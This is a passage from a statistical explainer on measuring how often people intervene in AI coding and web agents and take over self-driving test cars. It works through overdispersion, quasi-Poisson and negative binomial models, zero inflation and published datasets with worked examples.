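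A broader measure of human involvement, however, falls as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. This measure includes approving an action beforehand, which becomes impractical when a task takes hundreds of steps. A developer could therefore conclude that hard tasks need either more human input or less, depending on the measure.

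Users in SWE-chat also interrupted and pushed back more after asking the agent to write code than after asking it to explain or test code. Baumann and colleagues grouped English prompts by their wording and found 20 topics, which covered 48% of the prompts they analysed. User interface work and debugging of version-control metadata (the information attached to saved versions of code) each had a pushback rate of 74%.

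The 74% figures are weaker evidence of hard tasks than they look, because the groups consist of individual prompts. A complaint that a button is still in the wrong place can be put in the user-interface group because of its own wording. Grouping sessions by their first request, before any pushback, would avoid this problem. The analysis also excluded prompts of fewer than 30 characters, which removes short replies such as "continue" or "still broken", so the 74% isn't directly comparable with the overall 46%.

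A further problem with the version-control topic is that 61% of its prompts come from Entire.io's own repository. The company's product links agent sessions to saved versions of code, so this topic largely reflects one team working on one product. The repository also supplies about 16% of all sessions in SWE-chat. If its pushback rate were 20 percentage points higher than elsewhere, it would raise the overall rate by about 3 points.

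Tests built from these logs have the same imbalance. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns SWE-chat sessions into 242 tasks for evaluating coding agents. The tasks come from 61 repositories, but the largest two supply 32% of the tasks and the largest five supply 46%, while 24 supply only one each. An agent's success on the two largest projects can therefore raise its overall score even if it struggles elsewhere.

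### Four styles of supervision

The web-agent study by Guo and colleagues can separate differences between users from differences between tasks. Twenty people each did 20 tasks in a browser, with an agent that proposed actions and let them take over at any time. Ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, were the same for everyone, and each participant chose the other ten.

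The researchers calculated four measures for each user: how often they took control, how many steps they did for each step by the agent, how late in the task their steps came, and how often they handed control back. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the users into four groups:

- **Hands-off** users let the agent work alone.
- **Hands-on** users step in often and trade control back and forth.
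- **Collaborative** users step in selectively and consistently hand control back.
- **Takeover** users step in rarely and late, then tend to finish the task themselves.

The number of groups, k, was an input chosen by the analyst. The algorithm places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It therefore produces k groups even if the data have no distinct clusters.

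If 20 users have intervention rates evenly spaced one unit apart, the best division with k = 4 puts five neighboring users in each group. The sum of squared distances is 665 from the overall average and 40 from the group averages. The four groups therefore account for 94% of the variation, even though the users form no natural groups.

Guo and colleagues do not report comparing four groups with other numbers of groups. *Programming by Chat* does this for coding sessions, testing every number from 2 to 20 with the silhouette score, which compares each session's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The best score was 0.07, for six groups, so the researchers treat the groups as typical patterns without sharp boundaries.

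The hands-off group raises a separate difficulty because its members never intervened. Two of the four measures, the average timing of interventions and the share that ended with control handed back, are therefore undefined for them. The algorithm needs a number for each measure, and giving all these users the same one would make them more likely to be grouped together. Identifying people with a count of zero also doesn't require an algorithm.

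There is little data on the other groups. The records for predicting interventions contained only 11 intervention steps by takeover users, out of 131 steps in total. The study's totals are also hard to reconcile, because Guo and colleagues report 1,476 human steps overall, but their averages of 1.6 per shared task and 0.9 per self-chosen task imply only about 500. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the records may leave out the attempts that went worst.

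Some evidence suggests that the styles differ. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users in each group would intervene, and each model generally did best on its own group, except that the hands-on model did better on the takeover group than that group's own model. A more direct test would sort users by their ten shared tasks, sort them again by their ten self-chosen tasks and check whether they land in the same groups. The researchers call the groups stable but report no such test. Their data support the more modest conclusion that users vary in how often they step in and in whether they hand control back.

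### Distributions nobody has published

As of December 2026, no public study of coding or web agents appears to report how interventions are distributed across users or sessions. Without counts per user or session, nobody can calculate the index of dispersion or the share of interventions that comes from the busiest tenth of users.

Some existing records can't be used to count human interventions reliably. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from Claude Code that don't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context. *TraceLab* (2026) released a record of coding-agent use with a pseudonym for each user but without the text of the messages, so researchers can't identify corrections from what users wrote. It does confirm that exposure is unequal, since sessions average just over 9 requests but one in a hundred has 137 or more.

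SWE-chat is more promising because it includes full conversations, so researchers could count the interruptions in each session. They would probably miss some of the worst sessions, though, because the logs become public only when a developer saves the resulting code. If someone interrupts an agent repeatedly and then throws its work away, the session never enters the dataset.

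## Overdispersion and the negative binomial model

Published studies of coding and web agents leave out the distribution of intervention counts, but a developer with a private log can calculate it. The developer can start by checking how far the variance of the counts exceeds their mean. If the excess is large, two common fixes are the quasi-Poisson correction, which keeps the Poisson estimate and widens its error bar, and the negative binomial model, which gives each user a separate rate.

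### The index of dispersion

The index of dispersion, the variance of the counts divided by their mean, is 1 under the Poisson model if every unit has the same exposure.

In the invented record, the twenty users average 10 interventions each. The two heavy users are 50 above that average, six users are exactly on it, eight are 8 below and four are 9 below. The squared differences add up to:

2 × 50² + 6 × 0² + 8 × 8² + 4 × 9² = 5,836

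Dividing by 19 (one less than the number of users, because the mean comes from the same data) gives a variance of 307.2. The index is therefore 307.2/10, or 30.7.

The record doesn't list counts for individual sessions, but we can calculate their variance by assuming that each user's sessions follow a Poisson distribution at that user's rate. Part of the variance then comes from chance within each user's sessions. It equals the average rate, 1.00. The rest comes from differences between the users' rates:

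(2 × 5² + 6 × 0² + 8 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.9²) / 20 = 2.92

The total is 3.92 and the mean is 1, so the index is about 3.9.

The same record has an index of 3.9 by session and 30.7 by user because a user who intervenes often does so in all ten sessions, so the differences between users accumulate in their totals. Shuffling the sessions among users would bring the index for user totals down to about 3.9. Anyone who quotes an index therefore needs to give the unit.

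The Pearson statistic extends this idea to units with different expected counts. For each unit, the analyst squares the difference between the observed count y and the model's prediction μ, divides by μ, and adds up the results:

X² = Σ (y − μ)² / μ

If the Poisson model is right, X² divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of units minus the number of estimated parameters) should be about 1. For the twenty users, X² is 5,836/10 = 583.6, and dividing by 19 gives 30.7 again.

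A high value means that the counts vary more than the model allows. In lecture notes on regression, Breheny suggests calling the model overdispersed, not the data. A model with separate rates for heavy, middling and light users would reduce X² from 583.6 to 1.6, but this would be circular because the groups come from the counts themselves. A predictor recorded in advance, such as the type of task, could legitimately explain some of the excess variation.

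### Tests for overdispersion

Even Poisson counts have an index above 1 in nearly half of samples. If the counts for twenty users are Poisson with a common mean, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom and exceeds 30.1 only about 5% of the time. The observed X² is 583.6, far above that threshold.

Cameron and Trivedi (1990), in *Regression-based tests for overdispersion in the Poisson model*, proposed a test that also works when predicted counts differ. As R Documentation's *Dispersion Test* sets it out, the alternative to the Poisson model is:

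variance = μ + α × g(μ)

Here g(μ) is either μ, which makes the variance proportional to the mean, or μ², which gives the negative binomial variance. For each unit, the analyst calculates (y − μ)² − y. Under the Poisson model, both terms average μ, so their difference averages zero. The analyst then divides the difference by μ and regresses the result on g(μ)/μ, without an intercept, to estimate α and its standard error. With g(μ) = μ, the estimate of α is the average of ((y − μ)² − y)/μ across units.

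For the twenty users, the values are 244 for each heavy user, −1 for those with ten interventions, 6.2 for those with two and 8 for those with one. The average is 28.2 with a standard error of 16.5, so the test statistic is only 1.7 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04.

This result looks very weak beside an X² of 583.6 because the regression estimates the standard error from the spread of the twenty values, and the two values of 244 make that spread very large. Under the Poisson model, (y − μ)² − y has a much smaller standard deviation of μ√2. Real Statistics' *Poisson Regression Over-dispersion Tests* scales each value by this amount. On that scale, the average is 89 standard errors above zero. The data therefore rule out a common Poisson rate, but the size of α remains very uncertain because most of the evidence comes from two people.

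A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed counts are under the Poisson and negative binomial models. The statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. The 5% threshold for one added parameter is normally 3.84, but α can't be negative. When the Poisson model is true, the best estimate of α is exactly zero in about half of large samples, which makes the statistic zero as well. *Negative binomial and mixed Poisson regression* (Lawless, 1987) therefore uses a reference distribution that is half a point mass at zero and half a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This halves the p-value and lowers the threshold to 2.71. In smaller samples, the estimate of α is zero well over half the time, so even the halved p-value tends to be too large. For the twenty users, the statistic is about 294.

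One of Lawless's examples shows how ignoring overdispersion can make the evidence for an effect look much stronger than it is. Researchers had counted mutated bacterial colonies on 18 plates with different doses of quinoline, a chemical they suspected of causing mutations. The likelihood-ratio statistic for overdispersion was 10.4, with a halved p-value of about 0.0006. Switching from the Poisson model to the negative binomial barely changed the estimated effect of quinoline but increased its standard error. The estimate was still 3.6 standard errors above zero, down from 5.6.

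### The quasi-Poisson correction

The quasi-Poisson method assumes that the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean. The analyst estimates that multiple, the dispersion, by dividing X² by its degrees of freedom. The estimated rates stay the same, and each standard error grows by the square root of the dispersion. For the 200 sessions:

0.071 × √3.92 = 0.14

The 95% confidence interval becomes 0.73 to 1.27, about twice as wide as the Poisson interval.

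The corrected interval is still too narrow for judging how the agent would do with other users, because the calculation treats the 200 sessions as independent. How much wider it should be depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between users. Only the twenty user totals are plausibly independent of one another, and applying the same correction to them gives a standard error of 0.071 × √30.7 = 0.39 and an interval from 0.23 to 1.77.

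The quasi-Poisson method specifies a mean and a variance but no complete distribution, according to the documentation for the topmodels software package. A developer can therefore use it to put an error bar on the average, but not to predict how many users will never intervene or how many will intervene more than 50 times.

### Deriving the negative binomial

To get a full distribution, we can give each user a separate Poisson rate, as Greenwood and Yule did for munitions workers. A user's expected count is then v × μ, where μ is the average over all users and v is the user's multiplier. A user with v = 2 intervenes twice as often as average. The multipliers have a mean of 1 and a variance of α.

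The variance of the counts then has two sources:

- **Chance:** a user with multiplier v has a Poisson variance of vμ. Since v averages 1, this part averages μ.
- **Differences between users:** the expected counts vμ vary from user to user. Multiplying v by μ multiplies its variance by μ², so this part is αμ².

Adding them gives:

variance = μ + αμ²

This result holds for any distribution of the multipliers with that mean and variance. The negative binomial model adds the assumption that they follow a gamma distribution. Writing k for 1/α, its density is:

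f(v) = k^k × v^(k − 1) × e^(−kv) / Γ(k)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. To find the probability of y interventions, we average the Poisson probability over all possible multipliers:

P(y) = ∫₀^∞ [(vμ)^y × e^(−vμ) / y!] × f(v) dv

The terms containing v combine into v^(y + k − 1) × e^(−(k + μ)v), whose integral is Γ(y + k) / (k + μ)^(y + k). Putting the constants back gives the negative binomial distribution:

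P(y) = k^k × μ^y × Γ(y + k) / [Γ(k) × y! × (k + μ)^(y + k)]

For a count of zero, this simplifies to P(0) = (1 + αμ)^(−1/α). With α = 1 and μ = 1, it equals 1/2, the share of sessions without interventions in the earlier example of unequal fixed rates. As α approaches zero, the multipliers approach 1 and the model approaches a Poisson distribution.

The square root of α is the standard deviation of users' rates divided by their mean, so α = 1 means that the standard deviation equals the mean. The munitions workers' accidents had an α of about 1, from (0.69 − 0.47)/0.47². Chen and colleagues reviewed 62 asthma trials and estimated an α of 1.53 for patients' attacks, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 2.83. The planners of a later trial had assumed an α of only 0.42, which they stated as a "shape parameter" of 2.4. That parameter is k rather than α. Readers need to check whether a paper reports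 k or α, because overdispersion increases with α but decreases with k.

If users' rates are steady, α stays the same however long the developer watches them, but the index of dispersion, 1 + αμ, rises with the average count, μ. In the invented record, the index therefore rises from 3.9 for sessions to 30.7 for users, although α is close to 3 for both.

### Fitting the twenty users

The quickest way to estimate α is the method of moments, which sets the model's mean and variance equal to those of the data:

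α = (variance − mean) / mean² = (307.2 − 10) / 10² = 2.97

The alternative, maximum likelihood, chooses the α that makes the observed counts most probable. It gives 1.50, about half the other estimate. The table compares both fits with the data.

| Interventions per user | Users in the record | Poisson | Negative binomial, α = 2.97 | Negative binomial, α = 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
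| 1–2 | 12 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 3–20 | 6 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| 21 or more | 2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The moment fit matches the observed mean and variance exactly, but it predicts that 32% of users will have no interventions, and every user in the record had at least one. If 32% were right, the chance of finding no users without interventions among twenty would be about 0.05%. The maximum-likelihood fit predicts 16%, which would still leave only a 3% chance. Both fits also predict between three and four users with one or two interventions, but the record has twelve.

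The gamma distribution is the wrong shape for these users, whose rates fall into three separate groups. When α is above 1, a gamma distribution is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, so it can't have separate peaks. To produce the observed variance, it has to include many users with rates near zero.

The moment estimate of α is larger than the maximum likelihood estimate because it depends only on the mean and variance, and the two heavy users account for 86% of the squared deviations from the mean. Maximum likelihood uses every count, and the lack of zeros lowers its estimate. The standard error of the average rate is 0.39 with the moment estimate and 0.28 with the maximum likelihood estimate.

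Lawless ran into the same difficulty with real data on damage to cargo ships. After accounting for type of ship, year of construction and period of service, maximum likelihood gave an α of 0 and the method of moments gave 0.149. With α at 0, ships in the later period had 1.46 times the damage rate of those in the earlier one, with a 95% interval of about 1.16 to 1.85. With α at 0.149, the ratio was 1.40 and the interval was about 0.88 to 2.25, so it was no longer clear that the rate had risen. There were only 35 observations and nine coefficients to estimate, which was too little data to decide between the two values of α.

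A wrong shape matters less for some purposes than for others. Lawless considered true distributions with a longer tail than the negative binomial but the same relation between variance and mean. In his worst case, maximum likelihood understated the variance of the estimates by 17%, which makes the standard errors about 9% too small. But α was 0.5 or less in all his cases, so the error could be larger for users as unequal as these twenty. A forecast of how many users will never need to intervene depends directly on the shape, and here it would be badly wrong.

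### Reading a rate ratio from a regression

Unlike the twenty users in the invented record, real users differ in exposure, and the developer may also want to compare releases or types of task. A regression can handle both:

log(expected interventions) = log(exposure) + b₀ + b₁x

The term log(exposure) is an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. Suppose x is 0 for the old release of an agent and 1 for the new one. The expected rate is e^(b₀) under the old release and e^(b₀ + b₁) under the new one. Dividing the new rate by the old gives the rate ratio, e^(b₁). A ratio of 0.8 means that the new release has a 20% lower intervention rate.

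*Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) fits a negative binomial regression to counts of students' breaks from programming, with keystrokes as the exposure. The coefficient for silencing phone notifications was −0.210, with a standard error of 0.078. The rate ratio is therefore e^(−0.210) = 0.81, or 19% fewer breaks per keystroke. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of −0.363 to −0.057 for the coefficient, and exponentiating those limits gives 0.70 to 0.94 for the rate ratio.

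The same kind of model can help separate differences between tasks from differences between people. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) counted how many attempts students needed to solve programming exercises. For each student and exercise, they randomly chose whether a language model would comment on failed attempts and in what style. Comments that described the errors without suggesting fixes had a coefficient of −0.200, which means students needed 0.82 times as many attempts as those who received no such comments.

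Their model also gave each exercise and each student a separate baseline. The baselines varied more across exercises than across students, with standard deviations of about 0.26 and 0.17 on the log scale. An exercise one standard deviation harder than average therefore took about 30% more attempts, while a student whose baseline was one standard deviation above average needed about 19% more. A developer could make the same comparison for interventions if enough users worked on the same tasks.

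These models need a fair amount of data. In Lawless's simulations with an α of 0.5, nominal 95% intervals for the coefficients missed the true value in 8% to 10% of samples with 30 observations and in about 6% to 7% of samples with 90.

### Linear or quadratic variance

The quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models each have one parameter for overdispersion. The quasi-Poisson variance rises in a straight line with the mean, while the negative binomial variance contains the square of the mean and rises faster. Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007), in *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*, explain how this affects the estimates themselves. Fitting a regression gives less weight to observations with a high variance relative to their mean. The weights are:

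- quasi-Poisson: μ / dispersion
- negative binomial: μ / (1 + αμ)

Under the quasi-Poisson model, a unit with an expected count of 60 has 60 times the weight of a unit with an expected count of 1. Under the negative binomial with α = 3, it has about 1.3 times the weight, because the weights level off at 1/α.

Ver Hoef and Boveng compared quasi-Poisson and negative binomial regressions on aerial counts of harbour seals at 423 sites in Alaska, adjusting the counts to the best date, time and tide for seeing seals. The quasi-Poisson model gave an adjusted total of 38,884 seals and the negative binomial gave 80,609. Small sites had much more influence on the estimated effect of the date in the negative binomial regression, and this effect then inflated the totals at large sites. When Ver Hoef and Boveng fitted the small sites separately, the estimate for those sites fell from 84,343 seals to 5,091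 in three days, which made no biological sense.

They preferred the quasi-Poisson result because they wanted the total number of seals, most of which were at large sites. They also grouped the observations by predicted count and plotted the average squared error in each group. Above about 32 seals, the points followed the quasi-Poisson line much better than the negative binomial curve. But they see "no general answer" to which model is better.

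For intervention counts, the choice between a quasi-Poisson and a negative binomial model can determine whether an average describes sessions or users. If one user has 90 sessions and intervenes twice per session, and another has 10 sessions and intervenes 0.5 times per session, the quasi-Poisson estimate is 185 interventions divided by 100 sessions, or 1.85 per session. With α = 3, the negative binomial estimate is 1.26, close to the 1.25 average of the two users' rates. A developer planning for the total number of interruptions would want the 1.85 estimate, while one who wants to know what a typical new customer will experience should give users nearly equal weight.

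Assuming the wrong relationship between variance and mean can also make intervals wider than necessary. In a simulation in *Bayesian inference for generalized linear models via quasi-posteriors* (2023), the variance was proportional to the mean, and the negative binomial model gave wider intervals than a quasi-likelihood method. The quasi-likelihood intervals still contained the true values about as often as they should.

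### Zeros and people who never intervene

Intervention logs often contain many zeros, and a developer may suspect that some users never intervene. A zero-inflated model treats them as a separate group. A share p of users always has a count of zero, and the others follow a Poisson or negative binomial distribution. If P₀ is the chance that someone in the second group has no interventions, the overall share of zeros is:

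p + (1 − p) × P₀

Many zeros alone don't justify this model. *lots of zeros* (2019), a statistics tutorial, defines zero inflation as having more zeros than the distribution allows, and some distributions allow many. For example, a negative binomial model with a mean of 1 intervention per session and an α of 3 predicts zero interventions in 63% of sessions.

The next table compares three models with a mean of 1. In the zero-inflated model, half the units never have an intervention and the other half average two. Its variance is 2, the same as that of the negative binomial with α = 1.

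| Interventions | Poisson | Negative binomial | Zero-inflated Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| 1 | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 18% | 12.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The negative binomial and zero-inflated models differ most in the share of units they predict will have exactly one intervention. Many users will intervene once if they differ only in how often they step in, but fewer will if they split into people who never intervene and people who regularly do.

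A separate group makes sense if something prevents its members from ever having an event. Statistical Horizons' *zero inflated models* gives the example of the number of children born to 50-year-old women, some of whom are sterile. For coding agents, the closest equivalent is a session that runs overnight with nobody watching. If the log marks such sessions, the developer should leave them out of the exposure. A zero-inflated model is useful when the log includes both watched and unwatched sessions but doesn't mark which are which.

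Users who haven't intervened yet are a weaker case. In the web-agent study by Guo and colleagues, the "hands-off" users made no interventions in 20 tasks. But someone who intervenes once every 20 tasks on average has a 37% chance of not intervening in any particular 20. That chance falls to 14% over 40 tasks and to less than 1% over 100, so watching people for longer helps to separate those who rarely intervene from those who never do.

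In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about as often when they left all the code to the agent as when they wrote some of it themselves. Interruptions were also similar across these ways of working, at 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Full delegation is therefore a poor way to identify a "never" group, though these averages don't rule out a few people who never object.

Road-safety researchers have had a similar debate about roads without crashes. A zero-inflated model would imply that some roads are perfectly safe, but a road without crashes may just have little traffic or a short record. Lord, Washington and Ivan (2007), in *Further notes on the application of zero-inflated models in highway safety*, describe a "collective reluctance" to use such models in their field. The choice may make little difference. *Modeling young driver motor vehicle crashes* applied a zero-inflated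 Poisson model and an ordinary negative binomial model to crashes in people's first year of driving and found comparable results.

Some datasets have the opposite problem because they leave out the zeros. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) analyses 8,798 human interventions in 3,205 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by GitHub's coding agent. It counts only interventions with agent work both before and after them, and each of these pull requests had at least one. The average of 2.7 therefore describes only pull requests in which someone intervened, and it doesn't show how many had no interventions. An average of 2.7 among these pull requests would imply that 8% of all pull requests had none if interventions followed a Poisson distribution, or 36% if they followed a negative binomial with α = 1.

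### A series that is nearly Poisson

Some series of counts don't need a more elaborate model. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied self-driving incidents in a public database that relies on media reports. The incidents are harmful or troubling events rather than interventions, but the statistical question is the same. Over 128 months, the monthly count had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so the index of dispersion was 1.2.

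Once a trend over time was included, the negative binomial model barely improved on the Poisson. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 0.18, far below the threshold of 2.71. The reported Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower, is slightly lower for the negative binomial (268.79 against 268.97), but these figures don't include a penalty for α. Adding it would raise the negative binomial's AIC to about 270.8 and make the Poisson model the better choice.

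The series has no incidents in 57% of months. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.62 predicts 54%, so a low rate can account for nearly all of these zeros without zero inflation.

The result depends on what the researchers counted. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the variance at 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently for a version of the series based on when reports appeared. The database averages 7.5 reports per self-driving incident, so one widely covered crash can add many entries to a single month. Counting each incident once, in the month it happened, removes most of the overdispersion, just as merging repeated corrections of one mistake would in an intervention log.

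Deepfake incidents in the same database do require a model that allows more variance than the Poisson. After Abraham and colleagues adjusted for time, media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the Pearson statistic was still 185.2 on 99 degrees of freedom, about 1.9 times what the Poisson model implies. A negative binomial model with an α of 0.5 raised the log-likelihood by 18.5, giving a likelihood-ratio statistic of 37.

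The small improvement for self-driving incidents doesn't prove that the underlying rate was steady, because overdispersion is hard to detect when counts are low. With a mean of 0.62, even an α of 0.5 would give an index of only 1.3. Much larger differences between users can be missed in per-session intervention counts. If users average one intervention per 20 sessions and α is 3, the index by session is just 1.15, which is easy to mistake for Poisson variation. The same users' totals over 100 sessions each would have an index of 16.

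## Disengagements of self-driving test cars

California's records of self-driving test cars give the number of human takeovers for each car and the miles it drove, figures of a kind that published studies of coding agents leave out. In a disengagement, the car exits autonomous mode and the human driver takes over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement whenever the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. From December 2017, companies had to give the date of each disengagement instead of a monthly total.

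*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers the first two years of dated reports, up to November 2019. It analyzes four companies that had tested extensively on public roads, out of the 34 that reported disengagements.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
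| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | 1.8 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | 0.5 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | 1.9 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | 1.8 |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate of the four companies but the most disengagements, because its cars drove 63% of the miles. These figures are too old to show much about how any of the companies' cars perform today.

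Even at the time, disengagement rates were a poor basis for ranking companies. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where driving is harder than on a quiet suburban road, and each company decided which takeovers it had to report. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened and disregards cases in which nothing bad would have followed. The reports are more useful for studying how disengagements vary within a single fleet.

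### Differences between cars

Hong and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements per day for each car as a product of three terms:

u × λ₀(t) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the car's daily mileage, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's shared rate per thousand miles, which can change over time. Each car has its own multiplier u, which stays the same for the whole two years. The multipliers follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance α, as in the negative binomial model. If α is zero, all cars in the fleet have the same rate per mile at any given time.

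The next table gives the estimates of α and the p-values from a likelihood-ratio test of whether α is zero. The last column shows roughly how large α would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time, assuming all cars in a fleet drove the same distance.

| Company | Estimated α | p-value | α needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Cruise | 0.0000 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
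| Pony AI | 0.0000 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Zoox | 0.0197 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the cars in each fleet differed little. The high p-values are weaker support for this than they look, because the test gives a p-value near 1 when the best estimate of α is at or next to its lower limit of zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then about zero, which an ordinary chi-squared distribution turns into a p-value of about 1. Waymo's 0.97, for example, corresponds to a statistic of 0.001. Lawless's correction for this limit would halve Zoox's p-value to 0.42, which doesn't change the conclusion.

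An estimate of zero is also common when the true α is moderate. If α were 0.3 at Pony AI, meaning that the standard deviation of the cars' rates was 55% of their mean, about one sample in six would give an estimate of zero.

The test's power depends on how many cars there are and how many disengagements each one has. Averaging Cameron and Trivedi's (y − μ)² − y over n cars and dividing by μ² gives an estimate of α. If the true α is zero, the standard error of this estimate is:

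√(2/n) / μ

For Waymo, this is √(2/123)/1.82, or 0.07. For Cruise it is 0.16, even though Cruise had more than twice as many cars, because its cars averaged only half a disengagement each. With a fixed total number of events, a few cars with long records give a more precise estimate than many cars with short ones. The values in the table are several times the standard error because the estimate becomes noisier as α increases.

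The test would almost certainly have detected an α of 1, about the value for accidents among the munitions workers, at Waymo and Cruise. At Pony AI and Zoox, some cars could have had twice the disengagement rate of others without the test detecting it.

Pony AI's early record also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a high disengagement rate is due to the car or the period. In the first 200 days, all of the company's disengagements came from two cars, which each drove about ten miles a day. If both cars kept up that mileage for all 200 days, the fitted curve implies about 12 disengagements in 4,000 miles. That would be over a quarter of the company's two-year total in 2% of its miles.

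Those two cars may have been unusually unreliable, or Pony AI's software may have been immature at the time. If few other cars were on the road, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The model can account for the early disengagements with a shared rate that starts at about 10 per thousand miles and falls to 0.1, which leaves little variation for the car multipliers to explain. Hong and colleagues measured the uncertainty in this curve by repeatedly giving the cars random weights and refitting it. The results for Pony AI varied widely because they depended heavily on the weights of those two cars.

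### Differences between months

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same disengagements, which are in a public collection described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). They added up each company's disengagements by month and fitted a Poisson regression with miles as the exposure. The slope is the monthly change in the logarithm of disengagements per mile, so a negative slope means the rate fell over time.

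They then calculated the dispersion and applied the quasi-Poisson correction.

| Company | Dispersion | Slope | Corrected standard error | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Cruise and Zoox have dispersions close to 1, the value expected under a Poisson model. Waymo's dispersion of 2.03 is too high to explain by chance. With 24 months of data and two estimated parameters, a Poisson model would produce a value that high only about 0.3% of the time.

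The correction matters most for Waymo. The Poisson standard error of its slope was 0.011, which puts the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The corrected standard error is 0.016, which puts the slope only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 38% from the first month to the last, but the 95% interval runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Hong and colleagues had described the rate as falling from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor it rather than claiming progress. Cruise's and Pony AI's improvements remain clear after the correction.

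Even the corrected standard errors may be too small. The quasi-Poisson method treats months as independent, but a faulty release or a difficult new route could raise the disengagement rate for several months in a row.

### Why the two analyses are compatible

Waymo's monthly disengagement counts were about twice as variable as a Poisson model predicts, but there were almost no differences between cars. These findings are compatible because each analysis detects almost none of the clustering that the other measures.

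If a new release doubles the disengagement rate of every car in a fleet for one month, that month's total jumps, but no car looks worse than the others. By contrast, a car that always disengages twice as often as the rest and drives the same distance every month raises every monthly total by the same expected amount, so the totals still follow a Poisson distribution.

The test for differences between cars compares each car's two-year total with the total expected from its mileage. Months with unusually many or few disengagements don't make these totals differ if all the cars drove through them. The result is also evidence that one disengagement did not often lead to more in the same car, since that would have made some cars' totals much higher than others.

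Individual cars also had too few disengagements to show the clustering by month, which is visible only in the whole fleet's total. Waymo's fleet averaged 9.3 disengagements a month, so an index of dispersion of 2.03 implies an α between months of about (2.03 − 1)/9.3, or 0.11. This means the monthly rate typically differed from its trend by about a third. An average Waymo car had 0.14 disengagements per month of testing, which gives an index of dispersion of only 1 + 0.11 × 0.14, or 1.02.

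Hong and colleagues' own results support the idea that disengagements clustered in time. They fitted simple curves that mostly rise or fall smoothly, and a flexible curve that could follow several changes of pace. Compared with the best simple curve, the flexible one improved the AIC by 13.5 for Waymo and 19.0 for Pony AI, the two companies with high monthly dispersion, but by only 1.3 for Cruise. For Zoox, it was slightly worse.

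Shared software is a plausible cause, since one release can change the behaviour of a whole fleet. But Pan and colleagues point out that changes in routes or in the mix of cars could have the same effect, and so could a change in which takeovers a company reported. The state's reports have no field for the software version, but analysts could use the dates to check whether many cars' rates changed in the same week, and a company could compare those dates with its release history.

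### Clustering between companies

A few companies accounted for most of the industry's disengagements. Khan and colleagues summarize an earlier study of reports from September 2014 to November 2018, when test cars disengaged 159,840 times in 3.7 million miles, or about 44 times per thousand miles. Two companies accounted for about 147,000 of those disengagements. The four companies that Hong and colleagues studied averaged 0.11 disengagements per thousand miles over a partly overlapping period.

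One company's reports can determine whether the industry total rises or falls. Khan and colleagues counted 8,216 disengagements in the 2022 reports and 6,562 in the 2023 reports, a 20% fall. Apple submitted 73% of the 2022 total and 49% of the 2023 total. Without Apple, the count rose by about 50%, from roughly 2,200 to 3,400. Neither percentage change accounts for changes in mileage.

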